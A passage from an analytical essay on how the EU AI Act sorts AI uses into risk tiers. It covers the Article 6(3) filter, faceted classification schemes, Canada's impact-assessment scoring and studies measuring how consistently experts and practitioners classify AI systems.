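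The bar excludes a large share of the systems that might otherwise use the filter, because many entries in Annex III concern judgements about individuals, and software that contributes to such a judgement often evaluates a person. The systems that can still use the filter mostly do clerical work, such as scanning, filing and searching.

### The benefits office's tool meets the filter

The benefits office's tool reads, summarises and ranks claims. Whether these jobs count as helping to assess eligibility is debatable, but if the firm's instructions name that use, the tool falls under Annex III. The filter then produces a different result for each job.

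The part of the tool that reads documents has the best chance of being exempt from the high-risk category. The Commission describes a visa office whose software scans each file, converts the scans to text, sorts items into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and marks exact duplicates. It considers this a narrow procedural task, provided the software doesn't hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, or suggest next steps. A benefits office that used the tool only to turn medical letters and bank statements into searchable text would be in a similar position.

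Ranking the claims does not qualify as a narrow procedural task, because the draft names scoring and ranking as work that goes beyond one. It would probably fail as preparation too, because putting one claim above another evaluates both. If the tool ranks claims by how urgent they seem or how likely they are to contain errors, it draws conclusions from claimants' health and finances, and the bar on profiling excludes it in any case. Sorting claims by order of arrival would not evaluate anyone, but an office can do that without AI.

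The summary is the hardest to judge. The Commission allows software to change the structure or presentation of data, and a summary does that. But a summary also leaves things out, and choosing which lines of a doctor's letter to keep is close to labelling the others "less useful". As for preparation, the Commission contrasts general background, such as the relevant law, with a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. A summary of one claimant's papers is neither. The deciding factor is probably that caseworkers read the summary before the evidence. The firm would have a better argument if the "summary" were only a list of the documents and their dates.

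Under the draft, the caseworker's presence changes little. A provider may cite human involvement to show that the software's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement on finished work, but that involvement doesn't exempt a task that is none of these.

The answers change if the office uses the same software at a different stage. If caseworkers decided a claim themselves and then used the tool to make the decision letter clearer, the tool would be improving finished work. If managers used it to find decisions in last year's closed files that departed from the usual pattern, this use would resemble one of the Commission's examples, in which a public administration checks the quality of past eligibility decisions without proposing outcomes on live cases or rating its staff.

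The firm makes this assessment itself. It has to record the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does no profiling. The firm then registers the system in the EU database. The EU's July amendment removed two items from the database entry. The full assessment stays in the firm's files unless an authority asks for it.

When a provider successfully claims the exemption, neither its high-risk duties nor the deployer's apply, so the benefits office is released from its duties because of an assessment it didn't write. The Commission encourages customers to check the database before they buy. An authority that disagrees with the provider can order it to comply, and can penalize it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

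### Splitting a system into parts

Since the reading part might qualify and the ranking does not, the firm could try selling them as separate products. The European Commission anticipated this, and its draft treats several AI systems as one when they form part of a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A part that would have qualified for the filter by itself then loses the exemption.

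A separable part can keep its exemption only if it doesn't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Read literally, this condition would make a plain scanner high-risk as soon as somebody attached a ranking tool to it, because the tool would read the text the scanner produces. The Commission's visa example suggests a milder reading, in which only parts that shape the assessment count. The word "feed" doesn't fit that reading well, so the final guidelines could usefully include an example of a scanner connected to a ranking tool.

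The rule works best when one firm makes all the parts. The benefits office might instead buy a reader from one company and a general ranking tool from another, then have its own IT department connect them. Neither company may have intended the combination. The office could become the provider under Article 25 if it gave the ranking tool a new, high-risk purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the parties in such a chain share responsibility.

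Agents make the problem harder because an agent may choose its tools and steps only after a customer has given it a task. The Commission applies the same rule to agents and judges their linked actions together if they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. This again raises the question of who intended that purpose.

*KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, an article on the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, illustrates the question with an xAI bot that has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States since 4 November 2026. xAI's terms name the user as the "caller of record" and make the user solely responsible. According to the article, the AI Act governs this division of responsibility in the EU, although the Act has no separate term for AI agents.

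If the café owner asks such an agent to ring the applicants' former employers and report which three people to interview, each step looks harmless, since the agent only makes calls, takes notes and compares them. Together, the steps amount to selecting people for a job, which is a listed use. Under the Commission's approach, the agent's maker would be responsible if it had sold the agent as able to do anything and had not excluded hiring. A clause naming the owner as responsible would not change that, because it would not exclude hiring.

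### Who asks, whose data and which database

Some of the draft's boundaries depend on facts unrelated to how the software works. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to look for money laundering. Most entries in the law enforcement area cover authorities and those acting on their behalf. The accounting firm acts on its own behalf, so its system isn't high-risk under that area.

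A private firm acts on behalf of an authority if the authority delegates work to it or asks for its help in specific cases. If the police asked the accountants to run the same software over one client's books, the use might therefore cross the boundary, even if the books and the resulting list of suspicious payments were unchanged. The use would also have to match a listed one, such as profiling people during an investigation.

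There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there, since accountants can't arrest anyone and investigators should check a tip before they act on it. But a false alarm could still lead a firm to drop a client or report them to the authorities, and whether that happens depends on how accurate the software is, not on who asked for the search.

The draft's treatment of small businesses is more awkward. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but one of its examples seems to exempt a system that scores a sole trader only on business data. One can reconcile the two by separating the person from the data. A self-employed plumber is a natural person, but a system that looks only at the plumber's invoices and tax returns evaluates the business. However, an unincorporated business is not legally separate from its owner, so a lender that refuses the loan is refusing the plumber.

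Three borrowers show where this leads:

- For a plumber with no company, whom the lender scores on business accounts alone, the system is outside the credit entry, going by the example.
- For the same plumber, if the lender adds a personal bank statement, the system is probably inside it, because it now evaluates a human being's personal finances.
- For the owner of a plumbing company who personally backs the company's loan, the system is outside it, because the company is the main beneficiary.

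The company owner could lose a house because of that guarantee, just as the self-employed plumber could because of the loan. The first two cases involve the same borrower and perhaps the same score, and differ in only one input. A lender could avoid the high-risk duties by removing the personal data and keeping everything else. That might make the scores less accurate, which would be unlikely to help the plumber.

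In biometrics, the class can change with the database. The draft guidelines place software that compares or analyses faces in several positions:

| What the software does | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport | Not high-risk |
| Does the same and also searches a criminal database | High-risk |
| Admits people to a power plant by checking faces against a list of those allowed in | Not remote identification |
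| Searches recorded CCTV for a suspect, using stored biometric data | High-risk |
| Does the same for the police on live CCTV in a public place | Banned, or high-risk under one of the exceptions |
| Compares a face with those of human remains | Outside the biometrics area |

These uses therefore do not share a single class, and a regulator can learn very little from the label "facial recognition" alone. The power plant is an odd case because its software searches a list of many people, as identification does, but the Commission groups it with checks in which people knowingly confirm who they are, such as unlocking a phone.

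Emotion recognition has a similar boundary. Software that infers a customer's mood from the words typed into a chat window falls outside the rules. If it infers the mood from the rhythm of the typing, it uses biometric data and becomes high-risk, even though the customer sees the same chat window.

### When two sets of rules apply at once

A system can also fall on both sides of a boundary because the transparency duties apply in addition to the high-risk ones. The chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, is subject to both. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July, shortly before those duties took effect (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

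The filter exempts a system only from the high-risk duties. Suppose the benefits office adds a chatbot that only asks claimants for missing documents. Its work might qualify as a narrow procedural task, but claimants would still have a right to know that they are writing to a chatbot.

Categories also overlap inside the high-risk tier. Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first is a use listed in Annex III, and it may also be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. In such cases, the European Union's amendment has the provider follow the procedure in the product law. The filter doesn't help here because it applies only to Annex III, not to high-risk products. The duties also start eight months earlier for Annex III uses than for products, so a provider covered by both would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

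### Objections to the draft

Providers can fairly complain that the draft takes away much of the benefit of a closed list, because they must now also consult guidance that doesn't bind the courts and whose Annex III chapter alone runs to nearly 150 pages. The reply is that few companies need more than a handful of those pages, and the European Commission has put the draft on a website searchable by area. A company in doubt can also ask a service desk or the national authority. That help is still less than the official confirmation South Korean companies can request.

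A company could make a stronger objection, that the rules on broad marketing and on combined systems will cover harmless products. A general assistant doesn't become more dangerous because its maker forgot to exclude credit scoring, and the paperwork would cost a small developer proportionally far more than a large one. The Commission would probably answer that a maker can exclude the listed uses at any time, at almost no cost. That is true for a company with no customers in hiring, education or credit. A company with such customers would lose sales by excluding those uses, but it is the kind of company the high-risk rules are meant to cover.

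People judged by these systems have nearly the opposite complaint, that the provider has the most to gain from an exemption and also decides whether it applies. A rejected job applicant can't see the provider's full reasoning and may not know that the software exists. Supporters of the filter can point to the public database, the authorities' power to demand the assessment, and the penalties for deliberately misclassifying a system. But these safeguards depend on someone checking the provider's claim. The database will probably list many honest claims for scanners and duplicate-finders, and a ranking tool described as "document organisation" would be hard to spot among them.

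Relying on written purpose creates another gap. The ranking firm could exclude hiring in every manual, contract and advertisement, yet learn from its support calls that a third of its customers use the tool to sort CVs. The draft classifies tools by their described purpose, so the firm's tool might stay outside the high-risk tier. An authority could argue that a firm which helps recruiters over the phone is promoting the use, even if its written materials exclude it. The authority would need the support records to make that argument, but a database of intended purposes would give it no reason to ask for them.

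## Would describing uses by facets work better than sorting them into tiers?

In many of the boundary cases in the Commission's draft guidelines, a single detail determines the class. For the border gate, it is which database the gate searches; for the accountants' software, who asked for the search; and for the benefits office's tool, the stage at which caseworkers open it. A tier records the result but not the detail that decided it. Someone could instead record each detail separately and then work out the tier, roughly as librarians do with a faceted scheme.

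### Trees and facets

In a hierarchy, whatever holds for a broad category holds for everything inside it. Filtering job applications comes under employment, employment comes under Annex III, and Annex III comes under high-risk, so its place in the hierarchy tells you which duties apply. Kwasnik (1999), in *The Role of Classification in Knowledge Representation and Discovery*, counts this inheritance among the strengths of hierarchies.

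Designers of a hierarchy must decide which feature to divide by first. If they start with the kind of user, polygraphs appear under both police and border authorities, as they do in Annex III. If they start with the technique, the rules for police are scattered across the list. Kwasnik also points out that a good hierarchy needs fairly complete knowledge of its field, which nobody has of AI uses.

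In Ranganathan's Colon Classification, first published in 1933, librarians classify a book by combining symbols instead of choosing a ready-made category. A book on treating tuberculosis of the lungs in 1950s India gets separate symbols for the organ, the disease, the treatment, the country and the decade, with punctuation marks between them. The scheme can therefore classify books on combinations of topics that nobody foresaw. Ranganathan thought that five kinds of component were enough for any subject: personality (roughly, the thing the book is mainly about), matter, energy (a process or activity), space and time.

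He also set tests for the characteristics a classifier divides by. A characteristic should tell things apart, matter for the scheme's purpose, stay the same over time, and be something the classifier can find out. These tests work well on AI uses. The vendor's name is easy to find but irrelevant, since it doesn't make a ranking tool any riskier. The number of people affected is relevant but may change every month. Risk itself would be the most relevant characteristic, but the classifier can't find it out.

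### Annex III as rules over five concepts

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023), in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, reduced Annex III to five questions about a use. Golpayegani's doctoral thesis explains how. Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, marked up all 25 entries by hand, noting each element that seemed to make the use high-risk. Golpayegani then grouped the elements and looked for the smallest set that could still tell the entries apart. Five were left:

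- **Domain:** the area or sector of use.
- **Purpose:** the end goal. This is only one part of the Act's "intended purpose".
- **Capability:** what the technology does to reach that goal, such as identifying people from biometric data.
- **Deployer:** who uses the system.
- **Subject:** the person on whom someone uses the system, or whom it affects.

Each entry then becomes a rule. Point 4(a), on recruitment, comes out as:

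high-risk if (domain = employment) AND (purpose = recruiting, OR selecting candidates, OR placing targeted job adverts, OR analysing, screening or filtering applications, OR evaluating interviews or candidates) AND (subject = a natural person, such as a job applicant)

Capability and deployer can take any value. Point 6(e) fixes all five facets: law enforcement; detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime; profiling; a police authority or a body working with one; and a natural person. A use that matches is only likely to be high-risk, because the provider may still qualify for the Article 6(3) filter.

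Golpayegani needed 28 rules for the 25 entries in Annex III, since three entries cover two situations each. Of the 28 rules, 27 restrict the purpose, 25 the domain, 15 the deployer and only seven the capability. The two rules on polygraphs can also be written without restricting the purpose. So Annex III sorts mostly by use, with biometrics as the main exception.

The best practical argument for facets is that the same ones still worked when the law changed. Golpayegani repeated the analysis on five versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024. The permitted values changed, sometimes a lot, but the same five questions were enough each time. Golpayegani also wrote machine-readable rules for two of the versions, so software can check one description of a use against both, whereas a company that had recorded only "high-risk" in 2022 would have to assess the use again. The same method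 would let officials test a proposed amendment on systems already on the market.

### The three customers, coded

| Facet | Marketing team | Hiring department | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Marketing | Employment | Public services |
| Purpose | Finding useful reviews and articles | Screening job applications | Ordering and summarising claims |
| Capability | Ranking and summarising text | Ranking and summarising text | Ranking and summarising text |
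| Deployer | Private company | Hospital | Public authority |
| Subject | Customers who wrote reviews | Job applicants | Benefits claimants |
| Matching rule | None | 4(a) | 5(a), if this counts as evaluating eligibility |

The capability is the same in every column, so it can't explain the different results. Changing the other values one at a time shows which ones matter. If a café or a shipping firm replaces the hospital, the hiring use stays high-risk, because rule 4(a) applies to any deployer. If a charity giving out its own money replaces the public authority, the benefits use no longer matches rule 5(a), which covers only public authorities and those acting for them. Purpose matters in both cases. For example, a hospital that ranks suppliers' brochures falls outside rule 4(a) because it isn't recruiting anyone.

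Facets also help with real systems that a simple label would misplace. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, code Uber's Real-Time ID check, which compared drivers' faces with the registered account holder. Annex III's biometrics area excludes checks that people are who they say they are, so someone who looked only at the technique might leave the system out of Annex III. But drivers whom the system twice failed to recognise lost their contracts, and coded by purpose, the check falls under point 4(b), on decisions about working relationships. The paper also codes VioGén, software that Spanish police use to estimate whether a victim of gender violence will be attacked again. It probably matches two entries, one on law enforcement and one on public assistance, and a coder who had to choose one branch of a tree would have to leave one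 out.

The five concepts leave out the stage at which people use a tool. Whether the benefits office's tool passes the filter depends partly on whether caseworkers use it before or after they decide a claim. A coder could include the stage in the purpose, by distinguishing "summarising claims before a decision" from "checking claims after a decision", or a designer could add a sixth facet for it.

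The letting agency from earlier still matches no rule. Facets don't make its use high-risk, but they do record that a private firm selects tenants by ranking applicants. A regulator who later worried about tenant selection could search for that record. Even if the list of purposes had no term for choosing tenants and the coder had to write "other", the remaining four values would still describe part of the use, whereas a use in the AI Act's lowest tier doesn't have to be recorded anywhere.

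### Twelve million combinations

Some arithmetic explains why facets can describe so much. The vocabulary that Golpayegani and colleagues built for this purpose has 11 domains, 118 purposes, 32 capabilities, 17 types of operator (a group that includes deployers) and 17 types of subject. That is 195 terms. The number of ways to choose one of each is:

11 × 118 × 32 × 17 × 17 = 12,003,904

An extra domain would add one term to the vocabulary but more than a million combinations, too many for a committee to list one by one.

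Most of the twelve million combinations are nonsense, such as a court using emotion recognition to mark exams. Comparing them with the 25 entries in Annex III is also unfair, because each entry already covers many combinations. Rule 4(a) alone covers 17,408, since it includes eight purposes, four kinds of subject, all 32 capabilities and all 17 operators. The list falls behind because somebody has to change the law when a harmful purpose appears that no rule mentions, and that is slow however neatly the law describes its categories.

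### Two vocabularies for AI risk

The terms in that calculation come from VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, which extends AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, which lets software compare descriptions from different sources. AIRO has 56 kinds of things and 61 relations. One half describes a use of AI, and the other describes the risks of that use.

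The risk half addresses the problem described earlier, in which builders list causes, events and harms side by side. Golpayegani and colleagues separate the source of a risk, its direct consequence, its eventual impact on people and the measures that control it. For the unreliable hiring tool, unrepresentative training data would be a source, misranking older applicants a consequence, their lost jobs an impact and better testing a control. An auditor could then count lost jobs without also counting bad data.

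VAIR supplies the specific terms, 402 classes in all, but it describes what people do with AI far better than what goes wrong. It has 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk, compared with only four consequences and five impacts. Golpayegani explains in the thesis that the laws and standards the vocabulary draws on contain little about particular risks, which depend heavily on context.

Other researchers have reused this work, though less than the citation counts suggest. By July 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues had found 63 works citing the first AIRO paper and 58 citing the VAIR paper, with ten citing both. Of all the citing works, 22 reused AIRO and eight reused VAIR. IBM researchers built on AIRO to make an atlas of AI risks, and Nokia Bell Labs used the five questions in a template for impact assessments. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards,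 has merged both vocabularies into its Data Privacy Vocabulary, but only two studies had used them in that form.

This approach has had little testing. The 2026 paper models three uses, one of them invented, and the researchers picked all three because they were probably high-risk. For the thesis, Golpayegani tried each rule on two invented cases, one that should match and one that shouldn't. These tests confirm that the code does what Golpayegani intended, but not that the reading of the law is right or that two compliance officers would pick the same five values for the same system. Golpayegani also notes that the quality of the answer depends on the quality of the description someone enters.

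### Bans and products need more facets

The five questions aren't enough for the rest of the Act. For toys and medical devices, Golpayegani had to add the form the system takes, such as a finished product or a safety component, and did not examine the other product laws.

To describe the bans, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2025) found in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* that they no longer needed the deployer but had to add more facets: the data a system processes, the place of use and the harm the system causes. The place is easy to find out, but the harm isn't, and the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring all depend on it. They split harm into a consequence, an impact, a severity and an affected person, and accept that filling in these values takes a risk assessment and legal judgement. Harm, which facets were supposed to replace,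 is therefore still part of the description.

Writing the law as code can also settle questions that legislators left open. The Act bans manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", but the researchers' example rule requires the severity to be "extremely high". The rule would not cover a chatbot whose harm a coder rated merely high, although a court might well call that harm significant. Coding can also drop qualifiers. Golpayegani's table of the bans lists profiling as a capability but has no place for "solely", the word that limits the ban on predicting crime.

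These faults are easy to fix, and anyone can see and correct them because the researchers have published the rules. The researchers describe the framework as a supporting tool, not a substitute for legal advice.

### From answers to levels in Canada

Canada's federal government has used facets to assign tiers for years. Departments must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, according to Government of Canada guidance (2025). *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Government of Canada, 2025) lists 13 groups of questions. They cover the project, the reasons for automating, the risk profile, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact, the data, consultation, and safeguards for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

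Each answer carries points. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes two totals, a raw impact score *R* for the risks and a mitigation score *M* for how well the department manages them. If *M* reaches at least 80% of its maximum, the department can take 15% off the raw score. The current score *S* is therefore:

- *S* = 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is at least 80% of its maximum
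- *S* = *R*, otherwise

The level depends on *S* as a share of the highest possible raw score. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything above that is Level IV. Duties increase with the level, and at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

One published example is the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps officials manage their claims workload. It gives the tool a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score is also 30, which means the mitigation score was too low to earn a deduction. With the deduction, the current score would have been 25.5. The tool is Level I either way, and that level requires no peer review or notification.

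The claims workflow includes giving priority to active claims, which sounds much like the benefits office's ranking. Under the Commission's draft, a tool that ranked claims by urgency would probably be high-risk. The two systems may differ in important ways, and the Canadian officials may be right that little can go wrong. Still, a score can put a use that affects people's benefits at the bottom, while Annex III puts it near the top because of its purpose. Whether scoring or Annex III's method is better depends on whether one trusts the department's answers.

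### A sum can't reproduce the EU's bans

Adding up points assumes that each answer adds the same risk whatever the other answers are. The AI Act doesn't work that way. Suppose there are two techniques, emotion recognition (E) and live remote identification by police (L), and two places, an office closed to the public (O) and a public square (P). A points system could give each of these any number of points, written *w*, and ban every combination that scores at least *t*.

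Leaving aside the exceptions, the Act bans emotion recognition in the office and live identification in the square:

w(E) + w(O) ≥ t and w(L) + w(P) ≥ t

It permits emotion recognition of passers-by in the square, and live identification in the closed office, as high-risk uses:

w(E) + w(P) < t and w(L) + w(O) < t

Adding the first two inequalities gives w(E) + w(O) + w(L) + w(P) ≥ 2t. Adding the other two makes the same sum less than 2t. These results contradict each other, so no choice of points will work.

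A designer could fix the score by adding extra points for particular pairs, such as emotion recognition plus workplace, but with many such pairs the scheme becomes a list of rules like Golpayegani's. A sum is still reasonable where the answers are independent or a rough ranking is enough. Kwasnik's complaint about facets applies here, since a row of values doesn't show how the values affect each other.

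### Cut-offs, costs and gaming

Even a good description by facets doesn't determine where a company's duty to test its system should begin, so someone still has to draw that line. Canada uses a percentage score, but a rise from 25% to 26% makes no special difference to a claimant. Facets do make the line easier to argue about, because critics can see which answer changed the result.

Each facet also adds work. The web tool that Golpayegani built has five menus, which a provider could fill in quickly. An earlier version of Canada's questionnaire had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Those 85 questions seem reasonable for software that decides who gets a benefit but excessive for a tool that sorts incoming post, and people who find a form excessive fill it in badly. Star and Bowker (1998), in *Introduction*, describe the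 same trade-off in the International Classification of Diseases, whose designers had to give doctors a much shorter key than the full range of medical terms would need. Two coders can also disagree on each extra question.

Scores are also open to gaming. A project whose raw score is 28% of the maximum is Level II, but if its mitigation answers reach the threshold, the score drops to 23.8% and the project becomes Level I. An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays the score and level on the page and lets departments use the tool as many times as they need. This helps an honest team see what a safeguard would achieve, but it is equally useful to a team trying to find out which answer to soften. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, like the tools it reviewed from Dubai and Ghana.

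This is less serious than it looks, because the EU's filter also relies on self-assessment and outsiders can see less of the reasoning. Canadian departments publish their answers, so an outsider can see that a team claimed its decisions were easily reversible and ask whether that is true. Departments can get the deduction only by adding safeguards, which is also a decent incentive as long as the safeguards exist.

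### Scenarios instead of fields

Some scholars think the real problem is that the AI Act sets the level of risk before anyone has looked at a particular situation, and that neither tiers nor facets address this. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 paper, describes the Act's levels as the product of an abstract assessment by the legislators and the Commission. It adds that because many of the criteria are also abstract, providers and deployers have to do part of the concrete risk assessment.

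In *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023), Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and three co-authors object that the EU AI Act's categories depend on broad fields of application, so the law may overestimate some risks and underestimate others, especially with general-purpose AI. They propose assigning risk levels to specific scenarios instead, using a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. In that model, risk comes from the interaction of a hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and the response. Later work by the same group adds a proportionality test, which weighs the harm a restriction would prevent against its drawbacks.

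For the benefits office, the hazard might be a summary that omits a line of a doctor's letter. Exposure would depend on how many claims the office handles, and vulnerability on whether claimants have savings to live on while they appeal. The response would include caseworkers who still read the letter. A large office with poor claimants and hurried staff could be high-risk, while a small one whose staff read every letter might not be, even though all five of Golpayegani's values are the same for both.

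Rating uses by scenario comes closer than facets to what people mean by risk, and unlike a sum of points, it allows the parts to interact. But it fails Ranganathan's test that the classifier must be able to find out what the classification depends on. A software firm doesn't know how quickly caseworkers read at each of its customers' offices, and the classification would have to change whenever an office lost staff. Companies would lose the certainty that a fixed list gives them, and those with the most to gain from a mild scenario would be writing the scenarios.

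The method suits the people who write the rules better than those who have to follow them. Before adding tenant screening to Annex III, the Commission could work through scenarios with real figures on rejected applicants and how long they go without a home, then write a rule based on domain, purpose and subject. A letting agency would then have to check its software against those three criteria and could leave the risk assessment to the Commission.

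## Do people and models put the same use in the same category?

Even with only three criteria to check, a letting agency has to decide what its software is for, and two people there could decide differently. Researchers have measured how often classifications differ, mostly using the EU AI Act's categories, by comparing the answers of lawyers, engineers and language models.

### Measuring agreement

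The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two coders put in the same category. It overstates how well coders agree when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two officials independently review 100 uses in a department's inventory, and each marks ten as high-impact, but only five uses are marked by both. They still agree on 90 of the 100 uses: the five they both marked and the 85 that neither marked.

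The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each coder assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. To calculate p_e, we multiply the two coders' shares for each category and add the results. For the two officials that is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, but these cut-offs are arbitrary. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two coders, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and ordered scales.

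Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which can mislead when almost every answer is the same. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), experts checked 15 facts that a software tool had drawn from the documents of two AI systems. They accepted the tool's value in 62 of 72 answers, yet alpha was −0.03. With so many acceptances, chance alone would produce about as much agreement, and the few rejections didn't cluster on the same facts, so the low alpha doesn't mean the experts were guessing.

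Two coders can also agree perfectly and both be wrong. If two compliance officers believe that a person checking the output takes any tool out of the high-risk tier, they will give the same answer on every file and have a kappa of 1, although the Commission's draft guidelines contradict them. Kappa measures consistency, so checking whether the answers are correct requires an answer key. For the AI Act, only the Court of Justice could supply a final one, so researchers have had to use substitutes, such as an answer that a panel agreed on after discussion, a reviewer's corrections, or a key that a language model wrote.

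### Experts working independently

In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) applied the Commission's original 2021 draft of the law to a public German database in which organisations describe their own AI projects. They dropped 225 of the 760 entries, mostly because the descriptions were too vague to classify. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar classified the rest in batches of 50. Each committed to an answer before seeing the others', and the three met after each batch to discuss their differences.

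All three had independently chosen the same answer for 311 of the 514 entries in the final analysis, or 60.5%. Hauer and colleagues calculated that random labels would have matched 26% of the time, by cubing the final share of each class and adding the results:

0.3113³ + 0.0759³ + 0.6128³ ≈ 0.26

After a kappa-style correction for chance, agreement is about 0.47. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 68% to 74% of entries, or roughly 0.39 to 0.51 after the same correction. The corrected figures are estimates, because the calculation uses the final labels instead of each reviewer's own and ignores the option "not sure". Hauer and colleagues consider the agreement very high for descriptions not written with the law in mind. That is a fair point, but by the usual rule of thumb the agreement is moderate at best.

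The reviewers did not agree more often with practice. The legal scholar marked 59 entries "not sure", usually because the technology was hard to follow, and the computer scientists marked 65 and 47, often because the draft referred to so many other laws. All three were unsure about the same entry only three times. They usually settled disagreements quickly once they talked, which suggests that a lawyer and an engineer would classify more consistently together than alone.

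Coders agree more when the text shows which category applies. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements into three classes and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. They agreed most on duties to produce documents, and least on duties that address risks specific to AI, which took more judgement to recognise. The same difference appears when people classify uses. All five experts who assessed a hiring tool in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* classed it as high-risk. For a second tool, which divides images into parts, three experts chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell. The classification depended on the rule on biometric categorisation, and two of the five commented that the documents alone didn't support applying it.

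### Uses that experts could not place

Hauer and colleagues couldn't agree on how to classify 21 entries, even after long discussions, and left them out of their results. Eight of the disagreements were about whether the AI was a "safety component". One project made sea-ice maps for ships' navigators, and the reviewers couldn't decide whether a component has to be built into the ship. Another used AI to reduce noise in a hearing aid. Six more disagreements were about whether the system "interacts" with people in the sense of the transparency rules.

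*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, published in March 2023 by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, found a much larger share of unclear cases. It classified 106 systems that companies might use in ordinary office functions, again under drafts of the law. Of these, 19 were high-risk (18%), 44 were low-risk (42%), 42 were unclear (40%), and one might be banned. The high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the unclear systems turned out to be high-risk.

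The unclear cases were unevenly spread across departments:

| Function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 |

Recruitment and marketing were easy to classify because Annex III explicitly lists recruitment tasks and has no entry for marketing. Accounting was hard partly because the draft didn't say when a company that must look for money laundering or fraud is acting on behalf of the police. The Commission has since clarified this with its example of an accounting firm. Other questions, such as what counts as a safety component in predictive maintenance, have been harder to settle.

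The range from 18% to 58% reflects appliedAI's uncertainty about a law still under negotiation, so it is a poor forecast for the final Act. Discussions with EU institutions suggested to appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower class. It also expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class to be safe. If they did, the unclear definition would cost them money even where a regulator would have chosen the lower class.

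### Practitioners with a questionnaire

Most companies don't have a panel of experts, so many will use an online questionnaire that turns a few answers into a risk tier. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built one and tested it on employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 people classify their own AI projects, improved the tool, and then had 67 more use it unobserved.

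Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those named the question about EU product law. Answering it requires knowing whether any of 20 other laws covers the product and whether that law requires an outside assessment, which someone who designs battery-recycling robots can't be expected to know. Users in the observed group also struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act defines differently from some of the product laws it refers to, so an engineer who knows the machinery rules well might misclassify a system without noticing.

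Some people in the observed group misread the questions about practices banned under Article 5. They considered how somebody might misuse a system instead of its intended purpose. Almost any camera could be misused for a banned practice, so they could classify a system as banned even if nobody intended it for that purpose. Schnitzer and colleagues attribute the mistake to the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their results, whereas the high-risk rules describe systems.

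Only half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool on their own. In the larger group, people opened the definitions and examples most often. Only six of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, yet they rated access to an expert more highly than any other support. Each of the 78 participants classified a different system, so the study can't show whether two of them would have agreed on the same one. It also can't show how often they got the right answer, because the researchers measured difficulty and confidence rather than accuracy.

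One public questionnaire of this kind had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, according to Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They examined 12 compliance checkers and ran six test scenarios through the eight that use questionnaires. They found inconsistent results that users couldn't reproduce, and reports that gave a plausible risk tier without establishing the facts behind it. A checker's result depends on the accuracy of the answers people enter, and few of the checkers tested those answers for mistakes.

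### Five models and 628 startups

The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit linked to the 2023 study, carried out the largest classification exercise since the AI Act became law. For *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), it set out to classify every company in its directory of German AI startups, and 628 were eligible.

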